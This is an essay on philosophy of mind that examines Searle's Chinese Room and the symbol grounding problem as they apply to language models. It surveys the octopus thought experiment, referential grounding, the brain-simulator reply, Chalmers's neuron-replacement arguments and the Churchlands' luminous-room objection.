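Harnad proposed giving symbols meaning from the bottom up. The system first forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. With these it can tell two horses apart, but it can't yet recognise a horse as a horse, because the shapes blend into those of mules and donkeys. So it must also learn which features reliably distinguish horses from the animals it might confuse them with, which Harnad thought a neural network could do. The word "horse" is then a name for whatever has those features. Once the system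 has some names like this, it can learn others from descriptions alone. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes".

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties one kind of representation to another. A stored image of a horse has to be about horses before it can make the word "horse" about them. Harnad could partly agree, since he said that such an image no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. On his account, a causal history of dealing with horses connects the image to them. But then the causal history grounds the word, and it is an open question whether that history has to involve the system's own senses.

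### The octopus on the cable

A language model learns from text, so it seems to be in the position of Harnad's dictionary reader, with a far larger dictionary. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this case in 2020 with a story, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways write about, but it becomes extremely good at detecting which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering both of them itself.

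Unlike Searle's man, the octopus was not given a rule book. It worked out its own rules from examples, as a language model does in training. Bender and Koller thought it would eventually fail to pass for a person. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would not know what to say, because it has never seen a coconut. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has the words but no way to form and test guesses about the intentions, so its use of language should eventually differ from that of people who have such intentions.

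The prediction that the octopus would fail with coconuts has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort, and they altered the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The octopus is then like the man in Searle's room. It answers perfectly, and we are meant to feel that it means nothing by its answers. That may be right, but the altered story lacks the failure that was supposed to be the evidence for it.

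### What text keeps of the world

One explanation for the octopus's success is that the structure of the world affects which words people use together. Red is more like orange than like green, for example, so writers may mention "red" and "orange" together more often. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Training moves words with similar uses close together. If those uses reflect the structure of the world, the positions on the map might reflect it too.

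Coelho Mollo and Millière collect experiments that tested this. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed OpenAI's model GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen mixes. Red is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3 did well when they asked it for the codes of colour words they had held back. They also drew small grids out of text characters, in which the position of one character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After a few examples, GPT-3 could apply the words to grids it had not seen, including rotated ones, but smaller models could not. Liétard and colleagues had earlier examined how several models represented cities and countries. They could use these representations to predict map coordinates, and whether two countries shared a border, better than chance.

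In a more striking comparison, published in 2023, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard examined 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images. They found simple linear mappings that precisely converted one kind of model's vectors into the other's, and the larger the models, the more similarly their vectors were arranged. So networks trained only on words arrange things somewhat as networks trained only on pictures do. Merullo and colleagues used this similarity to feed a vision model's vectors into a language model through a linear mapping, and the language model often described the picture accurately.

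These results count against the idea that text contains nothing but text, but they don't show that a model's vectors are about colours or countries. The colour test is also easier than it looks, since web designers often write such codes next to colour names and GPT-3 may have read many of them. And matches in structure are easy to find. We can always pair off two collections of the same size, and nobody thinks this makes one a representation of the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and conclude that structure can help to ground a representation but can't do it alone, except perhaps for words like "and" and "or", which don't stand for things.

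### Could the same text be about another world?

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses this weakness to argue that what he calls an inherent ambiguity barrier prevents language models from understanding anything. He treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of concepts with words. People learn the concepts, the words, the pairing, and how likely each word is to come next in a given context. A language model starts with the words and learns only the likelihoods.

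Nissani imagines a community of intelligent ants whose world is so different from ours that they share none of our concepts. They could still have as many concepts as we do, and therefore as many words. He argues that the likelihoods with which their words follow one another could also be almost exactly the same as ours. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, the ants may as well use English ones. Their books would then have the same statistics as ours, although "hamburger" would stand for some ant concept. Learning those statistics would not enable a model to distinguish whether "hamburger" means hamburgers or the ant concept. Nissani concludes that the model's words are completely detached from their meanings.

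Nissani leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, but his use of likelihoods is a bigger worry. He supports each step with the slogan that what exists is possible. Since our likelihoods exist, the slogan shows that such likelihoods are possible, but not that they are possible in a world with nothing in common with ours. Our books record that red is close to orange, that Paris is north of Marseille, that people get angry when their food is burnt, and countless other connected facts. For ant books to show the same patterns, the ants' world might have to share so much of our world's structure that their concepts would not be entirely foreign. He also takes it as evident that current models have no inner set of concepts, which the experiments on colour and space put in doubt.

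Even so, he is right that statistics alone can't give the symbols meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point when they ask what ties a consistent web of words to our world rather than to any other world it might fit.

### Borrowed reference

They answer that the sentences about hamburgers were written by people who had dealings with hamburgers, not by ants. The model can't tell the two worlds apart from its statistics, but externalists don't think it needs to in order to refer. Similarly, nothing in your own experience proves that you aren't a brain in a vat, but on Putnam's view your word "vat" still refers to vats if you have in fact lived among them.

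People constantly borrow reference in this way. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and couldn't recognise it, yet we still refer to it when we use the term. We got the term from other people, many of whom got it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who handled the material. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such chains.

The comparison is imperfect because someone who learns about uranium from a book has touched other metals and been ill, and can relate the description to those experiences. A language model trained only on text relies entirely on borrowed reference. In a later post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case. Harnad's example of a book raises another problem. The word "uranium" in a library book gets its reference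 through the same chain, but nobody credits the book with thoughts about uranium. Searle's rule book has Chinese authors, so its symbols could inherit reference in the same way.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the model differs from the book because training has given some of its internal states a function. Predicting the next word concerns only words. But developers usually train a chatbot further by having people rank several of its answers to the same question according to norms such as truthfulness. They train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that network. Whether an answer about uranium is true depends on uranium itself, not on words about it. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information that helps the chatbot give true answers, it has acquired a function that involves the world.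 A false answer is then a failure of that function, much like an edge-detecting cell firing when there is no edge.

The weak point here is the people doing the ranking, who can reward only what they believe to be true, or what sounds true to them. Training may therefore select states that track the raters' opinions, which matters mainly where the raters don't know their subject. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the later post, raised a more general doubt. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple automatic controller so that it succeeds at its task, and he asked what makes the language model so different when humans judge success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has a very modest representation of, say, the temperature. They say explicitly that having grounded states doesn't amount to having a mind or understanding language, so getting from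 grounding to understanding requires a further argument.

Nissani asks what a language model could work out from the inside, while the externalists ask what its states are connected to. They don't disagree much about how the models work. Millière (2026) similarly traces the wider disputes about these models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.

### Cameras and robot arms

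Many current models take in images as well as text, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't settle the matter in favour of the robot reply, because senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives pixels may have learned only which patterns of pixels go together. If engineers attach a finished language model to a robot and use it to translate spoken orders into motor commands, its words don't gain new reference just because another part of the machine moves. On this point they are close to Searle, who argued that the man in the room would gain no understanding if the room were inside a moving robot.

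They are more interested in recent systems whose training links seeing, acting and succeeding. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these "vision-language-action" models on a mixture of images, language, readings of the robot's posture and records of its movements. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result. This partly answers the worry about raters, because whether a gripper has picked up a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

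These systems don't show that a program is enough by itself, since Searle's man could still do their arithmetic by hand and learn nothing about cups. But they are closer to the machine proposed in the robot reply than any system Searle knew at the time, because their connection to the world now shapes how they process input as well as supplying it.

### One link or several?

Part of the trouble is that people use "grounding" for quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

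- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as "hamburger" is connected to hamburgers.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of how the thing looks, smells or feels, and of what one does with it.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "bun" and "beef".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same thing by a word.
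- Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of facts, such as a database.

They hold that only the first solves Harnad's problem, because the others either connect representations to more representations or take meaning for granted. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind that matters but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

Although this could suggest that grounding is a single link that a word either has or lacks, Coelho Mollo and Millière also offer a thought experiment in which an important factor, the amount of information in the training data, varies by degree. An implant records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a network is trained on the recordings of millions of people to predict the next few seconds. The network's words would have the richest possible ties to sights, sounds and movements, although it would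 have received only recordings and, like a language model, never touched anything. The recordings carry far more information about the world than captioned pictures, which carry more than text. The three kinds of training data lie on a continuum, and so may the systems trained on them.

Even if whether "hamburger" refers to hamburgers is a yes-or-no matter, much about the connection between them is not. Someone blind from birth can use the word "red" to refer to red, and can know that red is closer to orange than to green and that ripe tomatoes are red, without knowing what it looks like. A text-trained model may be connected to hamburgers through what people have written about their price, their history and the objections of vegetarians, but not to their taste or weight. A robot trained only to pick them up would be connected to their weight but to none of the rest. It would be odd to call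 either system simply grounded or ungrounded, and there is no obvious single scale for comparing how grounded they are.

Searle could accept all this without changing his mind, since he thinks no number of such connections adds up to understanding. Harnad, who did more than anyone to make grounding the issue, later came to a similar view. He thinks even a robot whose symbols are grounded in the world would still lack the feeling of understanding.

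## Would a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain understand?

Supporters of the robot reply give the computer a body, while supporters of the brain-simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, change its program. The new program reproduces, in order, every neuron firing at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Schank's programs, by contrast, used stored information about restaurants. The new program can also run many processes in parallel, as a brain presumably does, and it gives the same answers as the speaker. If Searle denies that this machine understands the story, his opponents say, he must also deny that the Chinese speaker does, because the program matches her brain synapse for synapse.

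As of 2026, nobody can build a working copy of a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000. They think the field is small enough for one person's presence or absence to affect its course. Their survey is technical and does not cover questions about consciousness.

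### The water pipes

Searle first answered that this reply is an odd one for a supporter of strong AI to make. As he understood strong AI, the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, so we can study the mind without studying neurons. If researchers needed to know how the brain works to do AI, he wrote, they wouldn't bother with AI.

Some of his critics were happy to give up that idea. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, considered classical AI unlikely to produce conscious machines but thought systems that mimic the brain might. Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, and thought functionalists should describe the mind in finer detail, closer to the level of neural networks. In any case, Searle's complaint is about a research method. Strong AI, as he defined it, holds that the right program is enough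 for understanding. A brain simulation is a program, so if it understood Chinese, strong AI would be true even if its programmers had learned nothing about the mind by copying the neurons.

Searle's second answer was a thought experiment in which the man operates a set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close, and the pipes eventually produce an answer in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thought that the man and the pipes together might, he replied that the man could memorise the plumbing and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and would still not understand Chinese.

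The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument has a different basis from the original, which relied on Searle himself not understanding Chinese. The man at the taps only helps the pipes to work, so what he knows hardly seems to matter, and the argument has to rely on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. Leibniz appealed to a similar intuition with his mill. But a visitor inside an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals, and would find it just as hard to believe that anything there understood Chinese. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains don't understand either, since they work by altering the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. Having the man memorise the pipes makes his ignorance relevant again, but it also brings back the question of whether something in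 him could understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland found a separate mistake in how Searle extended his argument to neural networks. Searle was right that a simulation may lack some properties of what it simulates. So if the man simulates a neural network by hand and doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network doesn't understand it. If it did follow, the Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese either, because the man can simulate that too.

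Copeland also questioned whether a computer can simulate a brain at all. A brain may do things that no clerk could do by following rules, such as behave truly randomly, whereas computers normally use numbers that only look random. If so, the machine in the brain-simulator reply is impossible. But Searle's man couldn't carry out the brain's procedure either, and Mark Sprevak argued in 2007 that the Chinese Room would then be no use against a functionalist who thinks the brain is this more powerful kind of machine.

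### The brain's causal powers

Searle objected that the pipes reproduce only the order of the neuron firings, which he called a "formal shadow", and not the brain's power to produce mental states. He later called his view biological naturalism, which holds that processes in the neurons cause conscious states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. On this view, understanding is as much a biological phenomenon as lactation, and as likely to depend on a particular biochemistry. A formal program's only power is to produce its next step when a machine runs it. Anything else the machine can do comes from its materials, and the same program could run on different materials.

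Searle cited Weizenbaum's demonstration that a computer can be made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. He denied that materials like these, or wind, or plumbing, were suited to having intentionality at all. It is hard to see how he knew this, since he treated the question of whether Martians made of other stuff have minds as an empirical one. In Scientific American (1990), he also allowed that it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and said we don't yet know. He could rightly say that nobody has any reason to expect a mind in a set of pipes, but he couldn't show that the pipes lack the physical property of neurons that produces intentionality, because he had no account of what that property is.

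Other philosophers and psychologists have suggested what the property might be. Steven Pinker thought the brain's causal powers lie in patterns of connection that process information in the right way, and Boden thought biochemistry matters only because it supports functions that carry information. If they are right, pipes connected in the right way might have the same powers. Some research on anaesthesia fits this, since people seem to lose consciousness when the drugs disrupt the flow of information within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus. But the drugs also act on the chemistry of the cells, so this doesn't rule out Searle's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no definitive answer yet.

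Searle accused his opponents of a hidden dualism, arguing that if the same program could run on anything, even an immaterial soul, then the mind has no essential connection with the brain. Functionalists can reply that a program lying on a shelf does nothing, whereas a running computer is a physical object whose states cause one another. In 1996, Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that since recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody shows that following instructions can produce something with properties the instructions lack. However, a recipe, unlike a program, specifies ingredients, and Searle's complaint was precisely that the ingredients matter.

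This is also why Searle did not object to what he called the many mansions reply. Its supporters said that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires, and that these devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle agreed that this might happen, but he thought the reply made strong AI trivial. The original claim, that mental processes are computations on formal symbols, can be tested and rejected. If "artificial intelligence" means whatever artificially produces a mind, no such claim remains.

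### Storms, stomachs and artificial hearts

Searle compares simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm. Digestion would illustrate the same point, since a computer model of a stomach digests nothing. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a real one made of different materials. Someone with artificial legs also seems to walk, not merely simulate walking.

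These examples help Searle's opponents less than they seem to. An artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. So the artificial heart shows that a biological job doesn't always require biological materials, which Searle accepted when he discussed Martians, but it doesn't show that a program could do the job on its own. A program would be enough only for a property that depends solely on how the parts of a system affect one another. Chalmers calls such a property an organisational invariant, and holds that a simulation of an X is itself an X when being an X is an organisational invariant. Being wet isn't one, but playing chess plausibly is, since a game worked out entirely in numbers is still a game of chess.

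Understanding a story resembles chess in some ways. An answer about the burnt hamburger is right because of how it relates to the story and the question, whatever chemicals helped to produce it. Unlike a simulated storm, which leaves the street dry, a simulated Chinese speaker gives a real answer, which can tell someone outside whether the man ate his food. Searle could accept this and say that only the person outside is informed. He would also say that an adding machine doesn't literally add, because we do the adding with its help, and the philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with him about this.

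Searle set out the difficulty as a dilemma about the phrase "information processing". If it means what people do when they think about a sum, it includes knowing what the numbers stand for, and computers don't do it. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, computers do it, but so do typewriters, stomachs and hurricanes. In either sense, the computer has nothing special in common with the brain. In the 1990s he went further and argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. The molecules in a painted wall, for example, might happen to move in a pattern that matches the word processor WordStar.

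Block, Chalmers and Haugeland answered that a wall doesn't run WordStar, because running a program also involves what *would* have happened with different input. A computer that answers "4" to "2 plus 2" would have answered "5" to "2 plus 3". The wall's molecules would not have moved as the program requires if someone had tried to type another letter. This gives "information processing" a sense between Searle's two. In this sense, a brain simulation has something in common with a brain that a hurricane lacks, although it doesn't follow that the simulation's states mean anything. The comparison with storms therefore can't settle the matter, and will persuade only people who already think that understanding depends on what a system is made of.

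### Would it matter how the robot worked?

In the combination reply, which Searle associated with Berkeley and Stanford, the simulated brain sits in the skull of a robot that behaves exactly like a human being. Searle agreed that anyone would credit this robot with a mind until they learned that it ran a formal program. He thought they would do so only because of its behaviour and appearance, regardless of the simulated brain. If we knew that a man inside was shuffling symbols to move its arms, we would regard the robot as an ingenious dummy. By contrast, he said, we attribute minds to dogs and apes because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because we can see that they are made of stuff like ours.

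Searle would withdraw the attribution partly because we could explain the robot's behaviour without assuming that it had a mind. But a complete science of neurons might explain a person's movements in the same way, and we wouldn't conclude that the person had no mind. Searle could answer that we know from our own case that neurons produce minds, whereas we don't know this about programs. Still, learning about the program counts against the robot only if programs can't produce minds, which is the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Searle's prediction to cover even a spouse of many years who turned out to be a robot. But it also mentions a television episode, described by Pinker, in which a character begins a romance with another despite knowing from the start that it is an android.

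Supporters of the other minds reply ask how Searle knows that anyone else understands Chinese. They say he can only go by people's behaviour, and a computer could in principle behave just as well. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just computation and its output, because the room shows that these can occur without it. This answer depends entirely on the Chinese Room argument. It also doesn't help us decide whether fluent visitors from another planet understand us if we know nothing about their brains.

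The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem about evolution. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If a creature that only processed symbols could do everything that a creature with real understanding could, selection could not favour the one that understands, and it would be puzzling that understanding ever evolved. But selection acts only on the variations that arise. If the first animals to understand anything did better than rivals that could neither understand nor imitate understanding, then understanding could spread, even if some other mechanism might have produced the same behaviour. Blood could likewise have evolved because it carries oxygen, although other liquids could carry it too. So Searle can explain how understanding evolved, but on his view we still couldn't tell from behaviour which creatures had it.

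### One neuron at a time

The water-pipe example is persuasive partly because the pipes look nothing like a brain. Several philosophers have tried to remove this advantage by starting with a brain and changing it gradually. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was one of the first. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a comment on Searle's article, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined chips replacing more and more of the cells in your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. You would very probably go on speaking just as you do now. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, the only difference would be that you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

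The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which Searle does the work himself. A man named Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons put a tiny artificial neuron beside it. Searle controls the artificial neuron by radio from the Chinese Room, though neither he nor Otto knows this. When Otto's other neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in the room. Searle follows his program and works some valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases the same chemicals the old one would have. The rest of Otto's brain carries on as before. As the disease spreads, Searle operates more and more of Otto's brain. Suppose Otto speaks Chinese. He clearly understands it at the start, but by the end Searle, who knows no Chinese, is producing all of Otto's Chinese conversation by following rules, much as he did with the pipes.

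Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the most careful treatment of such cases. His argument is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks, but it bears on understanding because Searle came to hold that only a potentially conscious state can have meaning of its own. Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by its number of parts, each part's possible states, how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on outside input, and how the system's outputs depend on the parts' states. He argues that any two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain to fix their behaviour, will have the same experiences. He thinks this is true because of how nature works, though logic doesn't guarantee it.

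To test this claim, Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of him has no experiences, and imagines turning himself into it one neuron at a time. Since he has experiences at the start and the copy has none, his experiences must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way. If neither is believable, his experiences don't disappear, and the copy is conscious. Otto's understanding of Chinese could likewise vanish at a single step, fade, or remain.

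Suppose first that he loses all understanding of Chinese when one particular neuron is replaced. Surgeons could then switch his understanding off and on by swapping that one cell out of roughly a hundred billion. Any threshold, such as replacing half the cells, would be arbitrary. Surgeons could also replace the crucial cell bit by bit, until the loss depended on a few molecules. Chalmers accepts that small causes sometimes have large effects in nature, but says that in known cases there are always intermediate causes with intermediate effects. A sudden loss would require a discontinuity in the basic laws of nature unlike any we know of.

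Suppose instead that Otto's understanding fades. Chalmers describes Joe, a man halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He thinks as rationally as ever, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep, our abilities change too, but in Joe only the experience changes. Chalmers argues that blind people who insist they can see are no precedent, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

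Searle had described a different kind of fading in 1992. As the chips take over, you notice that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object in front of you. Chalmers replies that the brain has nowhere to hold the knowledge that you are going blind. The remaining neurons still do what they would have done anyway, which is to support the ordinary belief that a red object is there. Searle would hardly say that the chips produce the new belief, and no other part of the brain has changed.

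Fading understanding is in one respect easier to believe in than fading experience, because people often overestimate how well they understand things. A student may think she has followed a proof until she tries to explain it and finds that she can't. But Otto would explain the story about the hamburger as well as ever, connect it with other stories and correct other people's errors about it. Nothing he said or privately reasoned would differ from what he would have said or thought with his own neurons.

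The last possibility is that his understanding remains throughout, which avoids both the sudden loss and the undetectable one. But Chalmers extends the series by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records of the state of each part. Eventually one person does all the work, in something like the Chinese Room. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organisation has survived, even among marks on paper, the system still has experiences, though the person doing the work does not share them. Someone who accepts every step would also have to say that the system understands Chinese even though the person does not, a conclusion Searle found absurd.

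One can stop before that point. Searle himself allowed that silicon might turn out to have the right causal powers, so he could accept that Otto goes on understanding with chips in his head and still deny that a program is enough. Mogensen also points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only materials much like neurons can have the required organisation. The doubtful step is from many parts to a single clerk. A chip acts on its neighbours as a neuron does, but a written record of a neuron's state does nothing until the clerk reads it. One can reasonably doubt that the notes and the clerk still have the organisation of a brain. The replacement argument therefore supports an artificial brain built from separate parts more strongly than it supports a simulation run by one processor or one man.

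Chalmers adds a second argument for those who think a silicon brain might have different experiences from ours. Suppose the copy sees blue where he sees red. Somewhere in the series there must be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain and yet have noticeably different experiences. He imagines putting the silicon version of that part into his head as a spare, with a switch to change between it and the original. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk changes colour for him, but he notices nothing, even when paying full attention. If understanding depended on the material, a switch might likewise make a Chinese speaker lose and regain the meaning of a sentence while she was reading it, without interrupting her thinking.

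Carrying out such an experiment wouldn't settle much. Because the new parts have the same inputs and outputs as the old ones, the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not that was true. Chalmers grants that his arguments are about plausibility and aren't proof. Mogensen resists the fading argument partly by assuming that consciousness is vague, which would allow for stages at which it is neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

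The argument raises another problem for Searle, who held that a computer understands nothing. If Otto also understands nothing once his last neuron has been replaced, then his understanding must have either stopped with the replacement of a single neuron or faded gradually. Anyone who finds the sudden stop incredible has to accept that it faded, and so that a brain made partly of chips would understand Chinese to some extent. Questioning Otto would not reveal these degrees of understanding, because his answers would be equally good throughout. By contrast, anyone could discover the difference between Searle's French and his German by asking him about a story in each language.

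## How far can we trust the intuition that nothing in the room understands?

Searle's examples of the man in the room, the man outdoors and the man at the water taps all rely on readers finding it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. In his 1980 response to Searle, Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by prompting a strong reaction. They may be reacting to a detail that is irrelevant to the question. Readers of Searle's story picture one man, one rule book and a few slips of paper. If they would react differently to a more accurate picture of a program that can converse in Chinese, their reaction to the room is poor evidence about such programs.

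Few critics dispute that the man understands no Chinese, since people normally know whether they understand a language. One exception is Larry Hauser, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accused Searle in 2002 of concluding too quickly that the man understands nothing because he seems to understand nothing. Most critics instead question the further intuition that nothing else in the room understands Chinese either.

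Ned Block wrote in 1980 that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain things do not think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions. Steven Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think once they discover that our heads are full of meat. He also thought Searle was mostly exploring the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use outside stereotypical conditions. However, experience with computers doesn't always weaken the intuition. Roger Schank wrote in 1978 that his restaurant program understood stories, but by 2015 he held that no computer can understand what you tell it.

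The aliens are wrong about us, but this doesn't show that Searle is wrong about computers. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) denied that his argument had anything to do with common sense and said it rested on the axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics. So his critics needed to show that someone could find a similar axiom just as obvious and be mistaken.

### The man with the magnet

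Churchland and Churchland constructed a bad argument with the same form as Searle's. Its axioms are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are not luminance and are not enough to produce it. It follows that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. They imagined someone raising this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

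Maxwell's opponent supports the axiom about forces by describing a man in a dark room pumping a magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. But anyone can see that it is pitch dark.

Maxwell was right that the magnet sends out waves. The man shakes it too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for our eyes to respond to them. At one shake a second, each wave would be roughly 300,000 kilometres long. Maxwell could truthfully say that the room was full of a very feeble kind of light, but his audience would laugh. His opponent could add that speed is irrelevant, because on Maxwell's own theory the magnet already supplies everything essential. Searle similarly insisted that a slow thinker would still be a thinker.

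The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they allowed that his axiom that syntax can't produce semantics might be true. But they denied that he could know the axiom was true from how the room appears. Classical AI was a bet that the right internal handling of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the mental states people have. Anyone who starts from Searle's axiom has assumed that the bet will fail. The Churchlands also pointed out that similar intuitions had misled intelligent people before. George Berkeley found it unintelligible that waves in the air could be sound, and William Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be light.

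Searle answered that light and computer programs are not alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could discover that light consists of them. Searle thought a program's only power is to produce its next step, so he saw nothing left to discover about its 0s and 1s. He granted that his own computer gave off heat and a humming noise, and that his argument does not rule out a computer giving off consciousness too. But he held that this would be due to the machine's materials, which supporters of strong AI regard as irrelevant.

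Functionalists would reject this choice between abstract symbols and particular materials, because a running program is also a pattern of causes, as physical as a moving magnet. Searle's answer doesn't rule out that such a pattern could produce understanding.

Searle also claimed that his axiom is a logical truth, and tried to show this by supposing the opposite, that the symbols in the room do have Chinese meanings. In his example, the man gets bored and interprets the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window interprets them as predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which of these meanings the room is now producing. He saw no limit to the possible interpretations, and inferred that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

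Searle is right that some simple devices can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high means "true", the component computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If high means "false", the same component computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the component favours either interpretation. The chess example is harder to defend, for much the same reason that a painted wall doesn't run WordStar. The man can invent a game that fits yesterday's slips of paper, but his interpretation would also have to turn the replies to questions nobody has asked yet into legal moves. Searle did not show that a program able to discuss anything in Chinese would have a second interpretation that also fits new replies, so he has not established his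 axiom by logic alone.

The luminous room analogy also has limits. A physicist with a sensitive enough receiver could detect the magnet's waves in the dark, but nobody has an instrument that detects meaning. Maxwell also had a theory of how electromagnetism produces light, whereas the Churchlands admitted that nobody yet knows how even the brain produces meaning. Their example removes a reason to accept Searle's axiom without giving any reason to think it false.

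### How large and slow would the room be?

Pinker thought the magnet and the room mislead people in the same way. Both slow a process down, so that we no longer see the waves as light or think of the computation as understanding. People easily underestimate the difference in speed.

A language model might use 49 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, to produce each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes roughly two operations per parameter, or 98 billion per token, leaving aside some smaller calculations. A man who did one operation a second without stopping would need about 3,100 years to produce a single token and some 22,000 years to produce a seven-token answer about the hamburger. He would first have to work through the story and the question at about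 the same rate, so a story of 100 tokens would add another 310,000 years.

The rule book is also much bigger than readers probably picture. At 5,000 numbers a page and 500 pages a volume, the parameters alone would fill nearly 20,000 volumes, and the man who memorises the room would have to learn them all. A computer that produces 20 tokens a second does about two trillion of these operations each second, so the man, doing one a second, is about two trillion times slower.

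Searle's 1990 version for neural networks has a similar problem of scale. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the network's units and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and Searle said the whole group could not learn what the words mean either. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Churchland and Churchland calculated that simulating one with a person for every connection would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought we should presume that such a system could think if it faithfully reproduced a brain's pathways, though they did not claim to know that it would.

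Dennett treated speed as part of intelligence. He argued that an animal that can't work out what is happening in time to save itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. But Searle was asking about understanding, not speed, and a reply that arrives after 22,000 years can still be a good one. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition on thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

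Searle had a more general reply to arguments from scale. One man working step by step can do any computation that many units can do at once. Searle argued that if the man doesn't understand Chinese just by doing the computation, a fast or enormous machine doesn't understand it that way either. Searle accepted that a big enough gym might develop mental features that none of its members has, but he thought this would have nothing to do with computation.

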